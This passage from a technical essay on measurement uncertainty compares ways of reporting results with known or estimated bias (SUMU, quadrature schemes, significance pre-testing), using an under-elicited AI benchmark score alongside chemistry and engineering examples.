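when the bias is larger than half of u_c, and a quadrature formula when it is smaller. Since nearly all the misses are on one side, a multiplier of 1.7 is enough for a total of about 95%. (Westgard notes that medical laboratories use a similar formula, with 1.65 in place of 1.7, to check the total error of their methods internally.) For the AI model it gives 62 ± 8.25, with a coverage of 95.5%. But the true value is now above the interval 4.5% of the time instead of 2.3%. The trimming gets the overall percentage right by doubling the misses on the side where they were already happening, and the interval is still 65% wider than SUMU's.

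The sheet gives the example of cadmium in drinking water. The method reads 0.36 ng/mL low on a reference material, its combined standard uncertainty u_c is 0.24 ng/mL, and a sample reads 5.75 ng/mL. The sheet reports 5.75 ± 0.77 ng/mL, or 4.98 to 6.52 ng/mL, while SUMU would give a narrower interval of 5.63 to 6.59 ng/mL. If the bias is really −0.36 ng/mL, most of the extra width in the sheet's interval covers concentrations that the sample almost certainly doesn't have.

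### SUMU as a correction

SUMU makes the same correction as subtracting δ from the result, but applies it to the interval. This is useful when there is a practical obstacle to correcting the result itself. For example, an operator who can't change an instrument's software may still be able to set its acceptance limits.

SUMU doesn't help when the laboratory doubts the estimate of the bias. If the testers don't trust the 4 points enough to add them to the score, they have no better reason to move the interval by that amount. NIST's handbook page recommends adjusting the uncertainty when nobody fully understands the cause of a bias, but a wrong estimate affects a SUMU result as much as it affects a corrected one.

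Symmetric linear addition is safer here. Suppose the testers assume a shortfall of 4 points and the actual bias is different:

| Actual bias of the test | Coverage of SUMU (+9, −1) | Coverage of ± 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points too high | 11.5% | 97.7% |
| None | 65.5% | over 99.9% |
| 4 points too low | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 points too low | 65.5% | 65.5% |

The symmetric interval keeps its coverage for any bias of up to 4 points in either direction, which is a good reason to use it when the bias's sign is in doubt. The Czech chemists' bias of −0.36 ng/mL has a standard uncertainty of 0.19, so it is not quite statistically significant, and they don't consider a correction justified. Fotowicz (2010), in *Systematic effect as a part of the coverage interval*, uses a similar sum for a micrometer whose certificate gives a bias of 3 μm with a standard uncertainty of 1 μm. He interprets the 3 μm as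 the largest systematic error anywhere in the measuring range, and takes 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 μm as the expanded uncertainty of that error.

Under-elicitation can only lower a score, so the protection in the table's first row does not help the AI testers. They need protection against a shortfall larger than 4 points, and the two intervals perform equally badly in that case.

### Reporting the bias with the interval

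Phillips and colleagues ask that a complete statement give the combined standard uncertainty, the signed bias, and the expanded uncertainty with the bias included. For the AI model, these would be u_c = 2.5, δ = −4, and limits of +9 and −1.

If the testers publish only 62 (+9, −1), a reader who knows that they used SUMU can recover U = 5 as half the sum of the limits and the shortfall of 4 as half their difference. A reader who doesn't know may correct the score a second time. Adding 4 points to 62 and keeping the limits gives an interval of 65 to 75, whose coverage is 65.5%, as low as if the bias had been ignored.

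Once the zero rule has applied, a reader cannot work out the shortfall and U from the reported limits. Limits of +12.5 and 0 could come from a shortfall of 7.5 with U = 5, or from a shortfall of 10 with U = 2.5. The best estimate of the true score is 69.5 in the first case and 72 in the second. The symmetric 62 ± 9 is less informative still, because it does not show that there is a bias.

Changing the coverage factor also requires the separate figures, because only the u_c part of each limit scales with k. For k = 3, the correct limits on the score are 3 × 2.5 + 4 = 11.5 and 3 × 2.5 − 4 = 3.5. Multiplying the published limits of 9 and 1 by 1.5 instead gives 13.5 and 1.5, with a coverage of 98.6% rather than 99.7%.

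The loss is greatest when someone uses the result in another calculation, which the fourth requirement was meant to allow. For the balance that reads 4 g light with a standard deviation of 2.5 g, SUMU gives each weighing limits of +9 g and −1 g. A customer who adds ten weighings and combines these limits in quadrature gets +28 g and −3 g for the total. The true total is on average 40 g above the sum of the readings, so the customer's interval contains it only 7% of the time, no more often than if each weighing had symmetric limits of ±9 g.

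With u_c and the signed bias, the customer can add the ten biases to get −40 g and combine the ten standard uncertainties to get 7.9 g. It is then best to add 40 g to the total and report ± 16 g. Applying SUMU to the total would give limits of +56 g and 0. The second limit is 0 because the bias has grown tenfold and U only about threefold, so the zero rule now applies. That interval is valid, but it is 56 g wide instead of 32 g.

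## Combining the bias in quadrature

Many laboratories put a known bias under the square root instead of adding it outside. They do this in one of two ways, which Phillips and colleagues call RSSu_c and RSSU (RSS stands for "root sum of squares"). RSSu_c treats the bias as one more standard uncertainty and multiplies the total by the coverage factor:

H = k√(u_c² + δ²).

RSSU combines the bias with an uncertainty that already contains the coverage factor:

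H = √(k²u_c² + δ²).

With either formula, the laboratory reports y ± H. For the AI model's score of 62, with u_c = 2.5, δ = −4 and k = 2, RSSu_c gives H = 2 × √(2.5² + 4²) = 9.4 and RSSU gives H = √(5² + 4²) = 6.4. The formulas differ only in that RSSu_c multiplies the bias by k, so they are the same when k = 1.

People like RSSu_c because it is familiar and easy to apply. Students of measurement uncertainty learn the root sum of squares first, and *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) calls it the basis of the GUM's methodology. A laboratory usually keeps its uncertainty budget as a table with one row per source, and a bias can be added as another row. For the formula to be valid, each row must describe an independent error centred on zero, but this condition is easy to forget because nothing in the table checks it. Chemists also learn to combine bias this way from respectable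 sources. Nordtest's method does so, and both Koch and the University of Stuttgart's *Estimation according to NORDTEST* teach it.

RSSU appeals to someone who has an expanded uncertainty of 5 and a bias of 4 and wants to combine them into one figure. It also leaves the bias at 4, whereas RSSu_c doubles it to 8, although nobody thinks the test might be 8 points low. RSSU has the same form as the jet-engine engineers' root-sum-square rule, but it uses a known bias where they used a limit on an unknown one.

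### Coverage of any symmetric interval

The interval y ± H contains the true value Y exactly when the error y − Y lies between −H and +H. With a fixed bias and normal random errors, y − Y has mean δ and standard deviation u_c. Therefore

coverage = Φ((H − δ)/u_c) − Φ((−H − δ)/u_c).

This formula applies to every symmetric scheme, and with H = k·u_c it reduces to the earlier formula for a bias that the laboratory ignores. The second term is the share of results whose whole interval lies below the true value, and one minus the first term is the share whose whole interval lies above it.

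For k = 2 the two quadrature schemes have these coverages:

| Bias ÷ u_c | RSSU: H ÷ u_c | Coverage | RSSu_c: H ÷ u_c | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 95.4% | 2.00 | 95.4% |
| 1 | 2.24 | 89.1% | 2.83 | 96.6% |
| 2 | 2.83 | 79.6% | 4.47 | 99.3% |
| 4 | 4.47 | 68.2% | 8.25 | over 99.99% |

The third row agrees with Phillips and colleagues, who report coverage of less than 80% for RSSU and nearly 100% for RSSU_c when the bias is twice the combined standard uncertainty.

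RSSU fails because a square root gives too little credit to the smaller of two terms. In the AI example, H is 6.4 and the bias uses up 4 of it. That leaves 2.4 points for the random error, less than one standard deviation. In general the part left over is

H − |δ| = k²u_c² / (√(k²u_c² + δ²) + |δ|),

which shrinks towards zero as the bias grows. With a shortfall of 20 points, H would be 20.6 and only 0.6 would remain. The interval then ends almost exactly where the true value lies on average, so it contains the true value about half the time, and the coverage tends to Φ(0) = 50%.

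Averaging more runs lowers the coverage too, as it does when the testers ignore the bias. If all of the 2.5 is scatter between runs, averaging sixteen of them lowers RSSU's coverage from 83% to 62%. Coverage can also fall below nominal at a higher level of confidence. With k = 3 the nominal coverage is 99.7%, but for a bias of 4u_c, H is √(9 + 16) = 5 times u_c. H then exceeds the bias by only one standard deviation of the random error, so the coverage is 84%.

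RSSu_c, by contrast, always has a coverage of at least 95.4% for k = 2, but its interval becomes very wide as the bias grows. In the example from Phillips and colleagues with a bias of 4u_c, SUMU's interval fills 37.5% of the specification, RSSU's fills 56% and RSSu_c's fills more than 100%. An inspector using RSSu_c would therefore have to reject every part, even a perfect one.

Whether RSSu_c is safe also depends on the coverage factor. With k = 1 it is the same as RSSU and understates the uncertainty. For a bias of 2u_c, the interval y ± √(u_c² + δ²) contains the true value 59% of the time, compared with 68% for a corrected result ± one standard uncertainty. A reader who treats the quadrature total as an ordinary standard uncertainty will therefore overestimate the coverage at k = 1 and underestimate it at k = 2.

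For small biases the choice hardly matters. The measuring machine that reads 4.0 μm low has u_c = 5.3 μm, so the ratio is about 0.75. RSSU gives ±11.3 μm with a coverage of 91%, and RSSu_c gives ±13.3 μm with 96%. Symmetric linear addition gives ±14.6 μm, which is wider than either. RSSu_c is narrower than symmetric linear addition whenever

2√(u_c² + δ²) < 2u_c + |δ|,

and squaring both sides reduces this to |δ| < (4/3)u_c. Below that point, a laboratory that insists on a single number after the "±" gets a tighter interval from RSSu_c and still has at least its nominal coverage. This is a decent practical argument for the scheme, and it is the range in which the Czech chemists use quadrature too (they stop at half of u_c).

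### The AI score under each scheme

The next table gives every scheme's interval for a score of 62, with a known shortfall of exactly 4 points. The last two columns show how often the true score would be above or below the interval over many repetitions.

| Scheme | Interval | Width | Coverage | True score above | True score below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the score | 61 to 71 | 10 | 95.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
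| Ignore the bias | 57 to 67 | 10 | 65.5% | 34.5% | under 0.1% |
| SUMU | 61 to 71 | 10 | 95.4% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Symmetric linear addition | 53 to 71 | 18 | 97.7% | 2.3% | under 0.1% |
| Trimmed linear, 1.7u_c + \|δ\| | 53.75 to 70.25 | 16.5 | 95.5% | 4.5% | under 0.1% |
| RSSU | 55.6 to 68.4 | 12.8 | 83.2% | 16.8% | under 0.1% |
| RSSu_c | 52.6 to 71.4 | 18.9 | 98.5% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |

RSSU's interval is wider than SUMU's but contains the true score less often. Its lower end is 5.4 points below SUMU's, extending into a range where the true score almost never falls, and its upper end is 2.6 points below SUMU's. For any bias and coverage factor, SUMU's interval is no wider than either quadrature interval because its position accounts for the bias.

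When the symmetric schemes miss the true score, it is nearly always above the interval. With RSSU the true score is above the interval in about 1 repetition in 6 and below it in about 2 in 100,000. With RSSU_c the figures are 1 in 67 and 4 in 100 million. A reader who sees "62 ± 6.4 (95%)" will probably assume a 2.5% chance that the model's true score is above 68.4, but in the long run the true score is above the interval almost seven times as often as that. This matters to anyone who uses the upper end of the interval to judge how capable a model could be.

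### Expected squared loss

The square root in RSSu_c does have a derivation, which Krystek (2010), in *Bayesian theory of systematic measurement deviations*, sets out. Let X stand for the values that the measurand might have, given everything the laboratory knows, including the bias. These values have a mean x, which is the corrected result, and a standard deviation u. Now suppose that the laboratory reports some other value x′. The average squared distance between X and x′ is

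E(X − x′)² = E[(X − x) + (x − x′)]² = u² + 2(x − x′)·E(X − x) + (x − x′)².

The middle term is zero because X averages x. The sum of the remaining terms is smallest when x′ = x, which is why Gauss called the mean the best estimate. If x′ is the uncorrected result, x − x′ has the size of the bias δ, and the square root of the sum is the root-mean-square error, √(u² + δ²). For the AI model, this is 4.7 points for the uncorrected result of 62 and 2.5 points for the corrected result of 66.

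The figure of 4.7 correctly measures how far off a reported 62 is likely to be. It is also the right figure for comparing the two scores if the harm from an error grows with the square of the error. Krystek goes further and calls it the standard uncertainty of the uncorrected value, arguing that a laboratory that doesn't correct is using a model in which the bias doesn't exist.

Klauenberg, Wübbeler and Elster reject that step in *About not Correcting for Systematic Effects*. They agree that the formula arises from the expected quadratic loss, on which the GUM also bases its best estimate and standard uncertainty, and note that guidelines often use the formula. But they conclude that the result is not a standard uncertainty and may not be used in further uncertainty calculations.

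In the example, the possible values of the true score still have a mean of 66 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The figure of 4.7 measures their distance from 62, which is not their mean, so it isn't the standard deviation of any quantity in the problem. This matters more when someone combines several results, because the GUM's rule requires errors that average zero.

### The mean of four biased results

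Suppose the testers publish four independent scores for the same model, each with u_c = 2.5 and the same shortfall of 4 points, and attach an uncertainty of 4.7 to each. A reader averages the four. If the 4.7 were an ordinary standard uncertainty and the errors were independent, the mean would have a standard uncertainty of

4.7/√4 = 2.4.

But averaging only reduces the random part. The true root-mean-square error of the mean is

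√(2.5²/4 + 4²) = √(1.6 + 16) = 4.2.

The reader's figure is little more than half of the right one, and it gets worse with more scores:

| Scores averaged | Reader's standard uncertainty | True root-mean-square error | Coverage of the reader's "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 71.7% |
| 16 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.4% |

So a scheme that overstates the uncertainty of one result badly understates the uncertainty of the average of sixteen, even though the reader does the arithmetic correctly and follows the GUM's rule for independent results.

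For a difference between two scores, this method instead overstates the uncertainty, as it did with the balance. The correct standard uncertainty is 2.5 × √2 = 3.5, but two uncertainties of 4.7 combine to 6.7. The method also overstates the net bias when biases with opposite signs are added. The measuring machine's bias of −4.0 μm and the heat's +6.5 μm partly cancel, leaving +2.5 μm, but combining them in quadrature gives √(4.0² + 6.5²) = 7.6 μm, about three times the actual net bias.

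This is why Klauenberg and colleagues say that an uncorrected value and its quadrature uncertainty should not appear together in a calibration certificate. A certificate exists so that other laboratories can use its figures in their own calculations. They will treat the stated uncertainty as a standard deviation around the stated value, since the certificate gives them no reason not to.

Could the certificate fix this by warning that the errors are correlated? For the four scores it could. If each pair of scores has a covariance of δ² = 16, the GUM's full formula gives the mean a variance of

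(4 × 22.25 + 12 × 16)/16 = 17.6,

whose square root is the correct 4.2. It gives the correct 3.5 for the difference as well. But when two results have different biases, the covariance has to be δ₁ × δ₂, with the signs included. Anyone who knows the signed biases well enough to work this out could simply have corrected the results.

### A bias drawn at random

Quadrature is right when the bias is unknown and as likely to be positive as negative. D'Agostini (1996), in *A Theory of Measurement Uncertainty Based on Conditional Probability*, gives the example of an instrument whose zero point is slightly off. Nobody knows by how much, because the calibration had limited accuracy. D'Agostini describes the offset Z by a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ_Z, and the random error by one with a standard deviation of σ₀. For each possible offset z, the reading x implies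 a true value around x − z. Averaging over all the possible offsets, each weighted by its probability, gives a normal distribution centred on the reading, with

σ_tot² = σ₀² + σ_Z².

This is the same square root as in RSSu_c, but here it is a standard deviation and the reading is the best estimate, because the mean is zero. D'Agostini justifies the zero mean in a parenthesis by supposing that someone calibrated the instrument properly, which amounts to assuming that the laboratory has already removed any known offset.

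To see what this defence provides, imagine a large collection of tests whose offsets vary around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, each with a random standard uncertainty of 2.5. The interval y ± 9.4 contains the true value in 95.4% of cases across the whole collection. For any one test the coverage depends on its offset:

| Offset of the test | Coverage of y ± 9.4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9% |
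| 4 points, either way | 98.5% |
| 8 points, either way | 71.7% |
| 12 points, either way | 15.2% |

Only about one test in 22 has an offset larger than 8 points. The interval is wider than necessary for most tests and too narrow for a few, and nobody can tell which. Someone who uses many different tests gets the coverage stated on the label. But once the testers learn that their own test reads 4 points low, they can no longer treat it as a random member of the collection, so the 95.4% figure doesn't apply to it.

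A similar argument supports RSSU if the offset has a smaller spread. If the 4 points are a two-standard-deviation limit on the offset, then σ_Z is 2, and 2 × √(2.5² + 2²) gives 6.4, the same as RSSU. The two schemes therefore differ in whether they treat the 4 points as one or two standard deviations of an unknown offset, and neither interpretation applies to a known bias.

RSSU gives the intended coverage only if the offset varies in size as well as sign, and small offsets are common. If every test were off by exactly 4 points and a coin toss decided the direction, coverage would still be 83.2%, because the interval is symmetric. The only difference would be that the misses split evenly between the two sides.

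Results that share an unknown offset also remain correlated, as D'Agostini shows. With σ_Z = 4 and σ₀ = 2.5, the correlation between any two of them is 16/22.25, or 0.72. Dividing by √4 is correct for the mean of four results only if each has an independent offset, for example if four laboratories ran the test in unrelated ways.

In industry the same idea appears as the maximum permissible error, the largest error that a standard allows an instrument of a given class to have. Font Avila (2026), in *Using corrections to compensate systematic errors in measuring instruments*, argues that laboratories need not always apply corrections, and may instead treat the error as equally likely to lie anywhere within the permitted limits. In one example, a laboratory calibrates a dial thermometer at 100 °C against a reference thermometer. The reference needs a correction of 0.021 °C and has a maximum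 error of ±0.10 °C, while reading the dial contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.29 °C. With the correction, the expanded uncertainty is about 0.58 °C. Without it, the reference contributes 0.10/√3 = 0.058 °C, and the total is

2 × √(0.29² + 0.058²) = 0.59 °C.

The GUM offers the equal-probability assumption for cases where nothing is known about an instrument's errors. Strictly, that assumption does not apply here, because this laboratory knows that the correction is 0.021 °C. Ignoring the correction does no harm, however, since it is only 7% of the dial's 0.29 °C.

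Font Avila does ask for the known value when the error could matter. Someone who checks a balance at 200 g, where its permitted error is ±2 mg, can use the nominal value of a weight whose tolerance is ±0.3 mg. With a cheaper weight, whose tolerance is ±1.0 mg, they have to use the mass on its calibration certificate. The AI testers' shortfall is 1.6 times their standard uncertainty and can only go in one direction, so they should likewise use its known value.

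## Coverage when the bias is itself estimated and tested for significance

In practice a laboratory has only an estimate of its bias, and usually tests whether that estimate is significant. If it is, the laboratory corrects for the bias or enlarges the uncertainty. Otherwise, it treats the bias as zero.

Guidance for hospital laboratories follows this sequence. *Estimation of the measurement uncertainty and practical suggestion*, the Spanish guidance that Westgard discusses, has separate equations for an insignificant bias, a significant bias that the laboratory has corrected, and a significant bias that it can't eliminate. In *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty results calculated by two different methods*, a paper on ethanol tests, the external quality data showed no significant bias, so the researchers left the uncertainty of the bias out of one of their two calculations, as ISO's document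 allows.

Coverage now also depends on the error in the estimated bias, which a correction carries into the result, and on whether the test detects a real bias. If it misses the bias, the laboratory reports an interval centred on a biased value.

### A bias that the test usually misses

Suppose a laboratory measures nitrate in water. Its readings have a standard deviation of 1 mg/L and are on average 1.5 mg/L too low. To look for a bias, the laboratory measures a reference solution once. The certificate's uncertainty is negligible, so the bias estimate δ̂ has a standard uncertainty of 1 mg/L, the same as a reading. (This is realistic: in Koch's example the two figures were 2.3% and 2.2%.)

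The laboratory calls the bias significant if δ̂ is more than 2 mg/L from zero. Since δ̂ varies around −1.5 with a standard deviation of 1,

probability of missing the bias = Φ(3.5) − Φ(−0.5) = 0.691.

So the laboratory misses the bias 69% of the time and reports y ± 2 mg/L. The error of a customer's reading doesn't depend on how the test came out, so the earlier formula for an ignored bias still applies. It gives a coverage of 69.1%. (The two numbers are equal because the reading and the estimate have the same distribution and the same limit of 2.)

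In the other 31% of cases the laboratory corrects the result. The standard uncertainty is then √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 mg/L, so it reports y − δ̂ ± 2.8 mg/L. The nominal coverage is 95.4%, but the actual coverage is only 93.0%, because estimates that pass the test for significance tend to be too large in magnitude. With a true bias of −1.5 mg/L, only estimates beyond −2 mg/L lead to a correction (apart from a very rare one beyond +2 mg/L). These average −2.6 mg/L, so the correction overshoots by 1.1 mg/L on average.

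The overall coverage is the average over the two outcomes:

0.691 × 0.691 + 0.309 × 0.930 = 0.765.

A nominal 95% interval has 76.5% coverage over repetitions that each include a new bias estimate. If a laboratory studies its bias once a year and the test does not detect it, the laboratory's intervals will have 69% coverage until the next study.

The laboratory can improve coverage by keeping the bias's uncertainty in the budget when it drops the bias after a non-significant test, as Thompson and colleagues require. It then reports ± 2.8 mg/L instead of ± 2 mg/L, which raises the coverage in those cases to 90.8% and the overall coverage to 91.5%. Measuring the reference solution nine times would help more. The bias estimate would then have a standard uncertainty of 0.33 mg/L, the true bias would be 4.5 times that uncertainty, and the test would miss the bias only 0.6% of the time.

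### The same problem in other statistics

Statisticians call this pre-testing. An analyst tests whether a term in a model is zero, drops it if the test isn't significant, and then calculates a confidence interval as though they had always known the term was zero. *The large sample coverage probability of confidence intervals in general regression models* (Kabaila and Kuveke, 2017) derives a formula for the resulting coverage. Like the calculation above, the formula adds the contribution from cases in which the test is significant to the contribution from those in which it isn't.

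An analysis of data on heart attacks and recent use of oral contraceptives tested two interaction terms at the 5% level, dropped them, and reported a 95% confidence interval of 1.97 to 5.48 for the odds ratio. The coverage of such an interval can fall to 32.8% in the worst case, when the interactions are large enough to matter but small enough for the tests to miss. Keeping the two terms gives an interval of 1.15 to 11.13, so most of the apparent precision came from dropping them. *The coverage probability of confidence intervals in regression* (2010) reports similarly poor coverage after another common test, the F test.

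Coverage can fall that low in a laboratory too. If the bias estimate has a standard uncertainty of 3 mg/L rather than 1 mg/L, a bias of 4.5 mg/L is again 1.5 times its uncertainty, and the test again misses it 69% of the time. When the test misses this larger bias, the interval of ± 2 mg/L almost never contains the true value, and the overall coverage is 29%.

### O'Donnell and Hibbert's simulation

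O'Donnell and Hibbert used simulation to compare the coverage of different policies for handling bias. The policies were all sensible combinations of correcting a result and enlarging its uncertainty, both for biases that were significant in the test and for those that weren't. The simulation ran for 125,000 iterations over a range of true biases. It used Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into slices of equal probability and draws from every slice.

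Correcting for the bias every time, whether or not it was significant, consistently worked best over the whole range. Among the methods that instead enlarge the uncertainty when the bias is significant, SUMUMax (k·u_c + |δ|) worked best when the bias was estimated in the same run as the sample.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain this. With 125,000 independent draws, an estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of 0.06 percentage points, and with a tenth as many draws the standard error would still be only 0.2 percentage points.

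The nitrate example shows why always correcting works so well. The table compares that policy with three that use the significance test, for various true biases. All four keep k = 2 and the single reading of the reference solution. In the last column, the laboratory never corrects. It reports ± 2.8 mg/L if the bias isn't significant and ± (2.8 + |δ̂|) mg/L if it is.

| True bias (mg/L) | Test finds nothing | Always correct | Correct if significant, otherwise ± 2 | Correct if significant, otherwise ± 2.8 | SUMUMax if significant, otherwise ± 2.8 |
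|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.2% | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 84.0% | 95.4% | 84.6% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| 1.5 | 69.1% | 95.4% | 76.5% | 91.5% | 93.6% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 95.4% | 72.7% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 95.4% | 84.0% | 88.3% | 90.6% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 96.5% |

When the laboratory always corrects, the true bias cancels, leaving the reading's random error minus the estimate's. The distribution of this difference does not depend on the bias, so the coverage does not either. Every policy that includes a test has its lowest coverage at a bias of 2 to 2.5 mg/L, which is large enough to lower the coverage substantially if left uncorrected, but small enough that the test misses it fairly often.

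SUMUMax's low coverage also comes from the test. If the laboratory always added |δ̂| without testing, the coverage would be at least 97.7% for any bias. However, adding |δ̂| widens the interval. When the true bias is 1.5 mg/L and the test is significant, the SUMUMax interval averages ± 5.5 mg/L, about twice as wide as the corrected one.

Always correcting can also make the reported interval wider than necessary, which a comparison of coverage doesn't show. If the method has no bias, subtracting δ̂ only adds noise, and the laboratory reports ± 2.8 mg/L when ± 2 mg/L would have been enough. But the laboratory can't know that the method has no bias, and a non-significant result from a single reading of the reference is poor evidence for it.

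### Is a run bias a bias?

Kadis (2008), in *Evaluation of measurement uncertainty in analytical chemistry*, objects to how O'Donnell and Hibbert define the bias. In their procedure, the laboratory analyses a certified reference material once in each run (batch of samples) and corrects the batch for the difference from the certified value. Kadis considers most of this difference to be random variation between runs that belongs in the uncertainty.

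The argument starts from a model in which a single result contains the true value, a repeatability error and three biases, belonging to the run, the laboratory and the method. Without a correction, the standard uncertainty is

u = √(σ_ε² + σ_run² + σ_lab² + u_b²),

where σ_ε is the repeatability standard deviation and u_b the uncertainty of the method's bias. Correcting for the difference in the same run removes all three biases, but adds the repeatability error of the reference reading, the uncertainty of the certificate and an allowance for the mismatch between the reference and the sample:

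u_corr = √(2σ_ε² + u_CRM² + u_matr²).

Kadis expects u_corr to be at most slightly smaller than u. Suppose σ_ε is 2%, σ_run is 1.5%, and the laboratory and method contribute 1% each. With 0.5% for the certificate and 1% for the mismatch, u is 2.9% and u_corr is 3.0%, so the correction doesn't reduce the uncertainty. But if the laboratory reads the reference four times per run, u_corr falls to 2.5%. If σ_ε is 1% instead of 2%, a single reading is enough to reduce the uncertainty from 2.3% to 1.8%. Correcting each run is worthwhile when runs differ a lot and readings within a run agree well.

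Kadis also points out that the result of the significance test depends on which standard deviation the laboratory uses. Suppose the reference reads 5% high in one run. With repeatability alone, the standard uncertainty of the difference is √(2² + 0.5²) = 2.1%, so the ratio is 2.4 and the difference is significant. Including the variation between runs raises the standard uncertainty to 2.5%, so the ratio drops just below 2 and the difference is no longer significant. O'Donnell and Hibbert think the second kind of test often hides a bias. Kadis replies that a service laboratory's job is to produce results fit for their purpose, so it need not look for hidden biases if the customer doesn't need the extra accuracy.

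In *Reply to “Do we really need to account for run bias”*, O'Donnell and Hibbert (2007) maintain that the laboratory must account for run bias because the GUM requires correction for all recognised systematic effects. They add that their approach gives a realistic uncertainty rather than a "safe" one.

Both sides can report correct coverage because they consider different kinds of repetition. If the run, laboratory and method biases all change with each repetition, Kadis's uncorrected interval of ± 5.7% has its nominal coverage. For a run in which the three biases add up to 4%, its coverage is only 81%. A customer whose samples are all analysed in one run has more reason to want the correction than one who sends a sample every week.

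Kadis supports correcting for bias in some cases, and gives an example in which chemists wrongly left a correction out. Laboratories calibrate pH meters with buffer solutions, whose pH they often determine by comparison with a primary standard. The boundary between the two solutions produces a small voltage that distorts the comparison. The international recommendations allowed for an error anywhere within ±0.01 (a standard uncertainty of 0.006) and arrived at an expanded uncertainty of 0.015. Yet for one pair of solutions, five determinations over nearly 30 years gave an average error of 0.008, with a standard uncertainty of 0.001. Subtracting 0.008 would reduce the expanded uncertainty to 0.006.

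The bias there is eight times its standard uncertainty, so no one needs a borderline significance test. It also meets Kadis's other conditions: chemists understand the cause, the estimate is accurate, and the correction usefully reduces the uncertainty. By contrast, a difference seen once in one run has no known cause and rests on a single reading.

### When a non-significant bias matters

Maroto, Boqué and Riu (2002), in *Should non-significant bias be included in the uncertainty budget?*, simulated laboratories that test a biased method, find no significant bias and go on to use it. They concluded that the uncertainty should include the observed non-significant bias when the uncertainty of the bias is at least 30% of the overall uncertainty.

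A second simulation covered proportional bias, which a laboratory estimates from recovery. The laboratory ignored a non-significant bias but kept its uncertainty in the budget. Maroto, Boqué and colleagues (2003), in *Effect of non-significant proportional bias in the final measurement uncertainty*, found that this could understate the uncertainty of results when bias contributed more than 20% of the total, and especially above 50%.

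A calculation for normal errors gives a sense of these levels. Take a true bias of twice its standard uncertainty, which the test misses half the time, and read the percentages as the standard uncertainty of the bias divided by the combined standard uncertainty. When the test has missed the bias, the coverage is:

| Bias uncertainty as a share of the total | Coverage if the budget includes it | Coverage if the budget omits it |
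|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.2% | 93.6% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| 50% | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| 71% (the nitrate laboratory) | 79.6% | 50.0% |

At a share of 20%, the loss of coverage is about one percentage point, which few laboratories would notice. At 50%, the loss is serious even when the budget includes the uncertainty of the bias. Coverage falls smoothly as the share grows, so it matters little whether the limit is 20% or 30%. A laboratory can calculate the share from its own budget, so it can use either limit without knowing its true bias.

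Including the observed bias works well in the nitrate example. If the laboratory puts δ̂ under the square root when the test isn't significant and corrects for the bias when it is, the overall coverage for a true bias of 1.5 mg/L rises from 91.5% to 95.7%. Adding |δ̂| linearly instead gives 96.6%. The nonsignificant estimates average −1.0 mg/L instead of −1.5 mg/L, but the uncertainty of the bias compensates for this.

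Some laboratories don't test the bias for significance. According to *The top-down approach to measurement uncertainty*, the method of Eurolab, a European federation of laboratories, always includes the average deviation from the reference in the uncertainty, as Nordtest's does. For the nitrate laboratory, this gives coverage of about 97% or more, whatever the true bias. It also has the other faults of adding the bias in quadrature.

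### What reviewers recommend

Everyone who has compared these methods prefers a correction where one is possible and well founded, but they disagree about how to treat results that stay uncorrected. Westgard would shift the interval, and says that Phillips and colleagues and Maroto and colleagues recommended the same. Many laboratories won't report an asymmetric interval, and for them chemists have worked out a symmetric one with a coverage of exactly 95%. Its half-width H is found from the earlier formula for the coverage of symmetric intervals. If H is written as m·u_c + |δ|, the multiplier m is 1.96 when there is no bias, 1.77 for a bias of 0.25u_c, 1.68 for 0.5u_c and about 1.65 from 1u_c upwards. The Czech chemists' 1.7 is a rounded value of m.

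That formula assumes δ is known. When δ is estimated, the coverage is no longer exact, but the method remains safe if u_c includes the uncertainty of the bias and the laboratory applies the method every time, not only after a significant test. With a multiplier of 1.645, the nitrate laboratory's coverage is 96.5% for a bias of 1.5 mg/L and approaches 95% as the bias grows. When u_c rests on only a few readings, the multiplier also depends on the degrees of freedom and is awkward to calculate. Some chemists then prefer quadrature with a larger k from Student's t, which is reasonable if the bias is modest.

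Frenkel, Farrance and Badrick (2019), in *Bias in analytical chemistry*, review several ways of enlarging the uncertainty and propose correcting the bias wherever possible. After correction, they combine the standard uncertainties of the bias and the measurement in quadrature, which is the calculation behind the "always correct" column above. They warn that laboratories often use an incomplete formula for the uncertainty of the bias. Underestimating this uncertainty makes the corrected interval too narrow and makes chance differences look significant.

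Frenkel and colleagues suggest drawing the distributions of the test result and the reference value and calculating how much they overlap, instead of using a yes-or-no test. Identical distributions overlap by 100%. If both are normal with the same standard deviation, a difference just large enough to be significant corresponds to an overlap of about 16%, and a difference of 1.5 times its standard uncertainty to 29%. These two cases are not very different, yet a test would have the laboratory correct the first bias and ignore the second. The laboratory must still decide what to do at 29%, however, and if it ignores any bias below a chosen limit, coverage suffers in the same way as with a test.

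## Asymmetric intervals from Monte Carlo propagation of a one-sided effect

Under-elicitation is a one-sided effect, so testers know that the shortfall in an AI model's score isn't negative, even if they don't know how large it is. Their uncertainty about the shortfall is therefore asymmetric, and a "± U" interval may describe it badly.

### The cosine error and the titration overshoot

In one of two examples in clause F.2.4.4 of the GUM, someone measures the height of a column of liquid with a device that should be vertical. If the device leans by a small angle β, it measures along a slanted line, and the result is too long by a factor of 1/cos β, a relative excess of about β²/2. Leaning in either direction lengthens the result, so the errors never cancel.

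Suppose the tilt varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ (in radians). If the device can lean in only one plane, the relative excess has mean σ²/2 and standard deviation σ²/√2. If it can also lean forwards and backwards by similar amounts, both are σ². For a 1 m column and a σ of 1°, the device reads 0.15 mm too long on average in the first case and 0.30 mm in the second. The most probable excess is zero in both cases, but JCGM corrects by the mean.

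The other example is a titration, in which a chemist adds a reagent until a signal shows that the reaction is complete. The amount added is always slightly more than the amount needed. JCGM's procedure is to assume a distribution for the excess and take its mean and variance:

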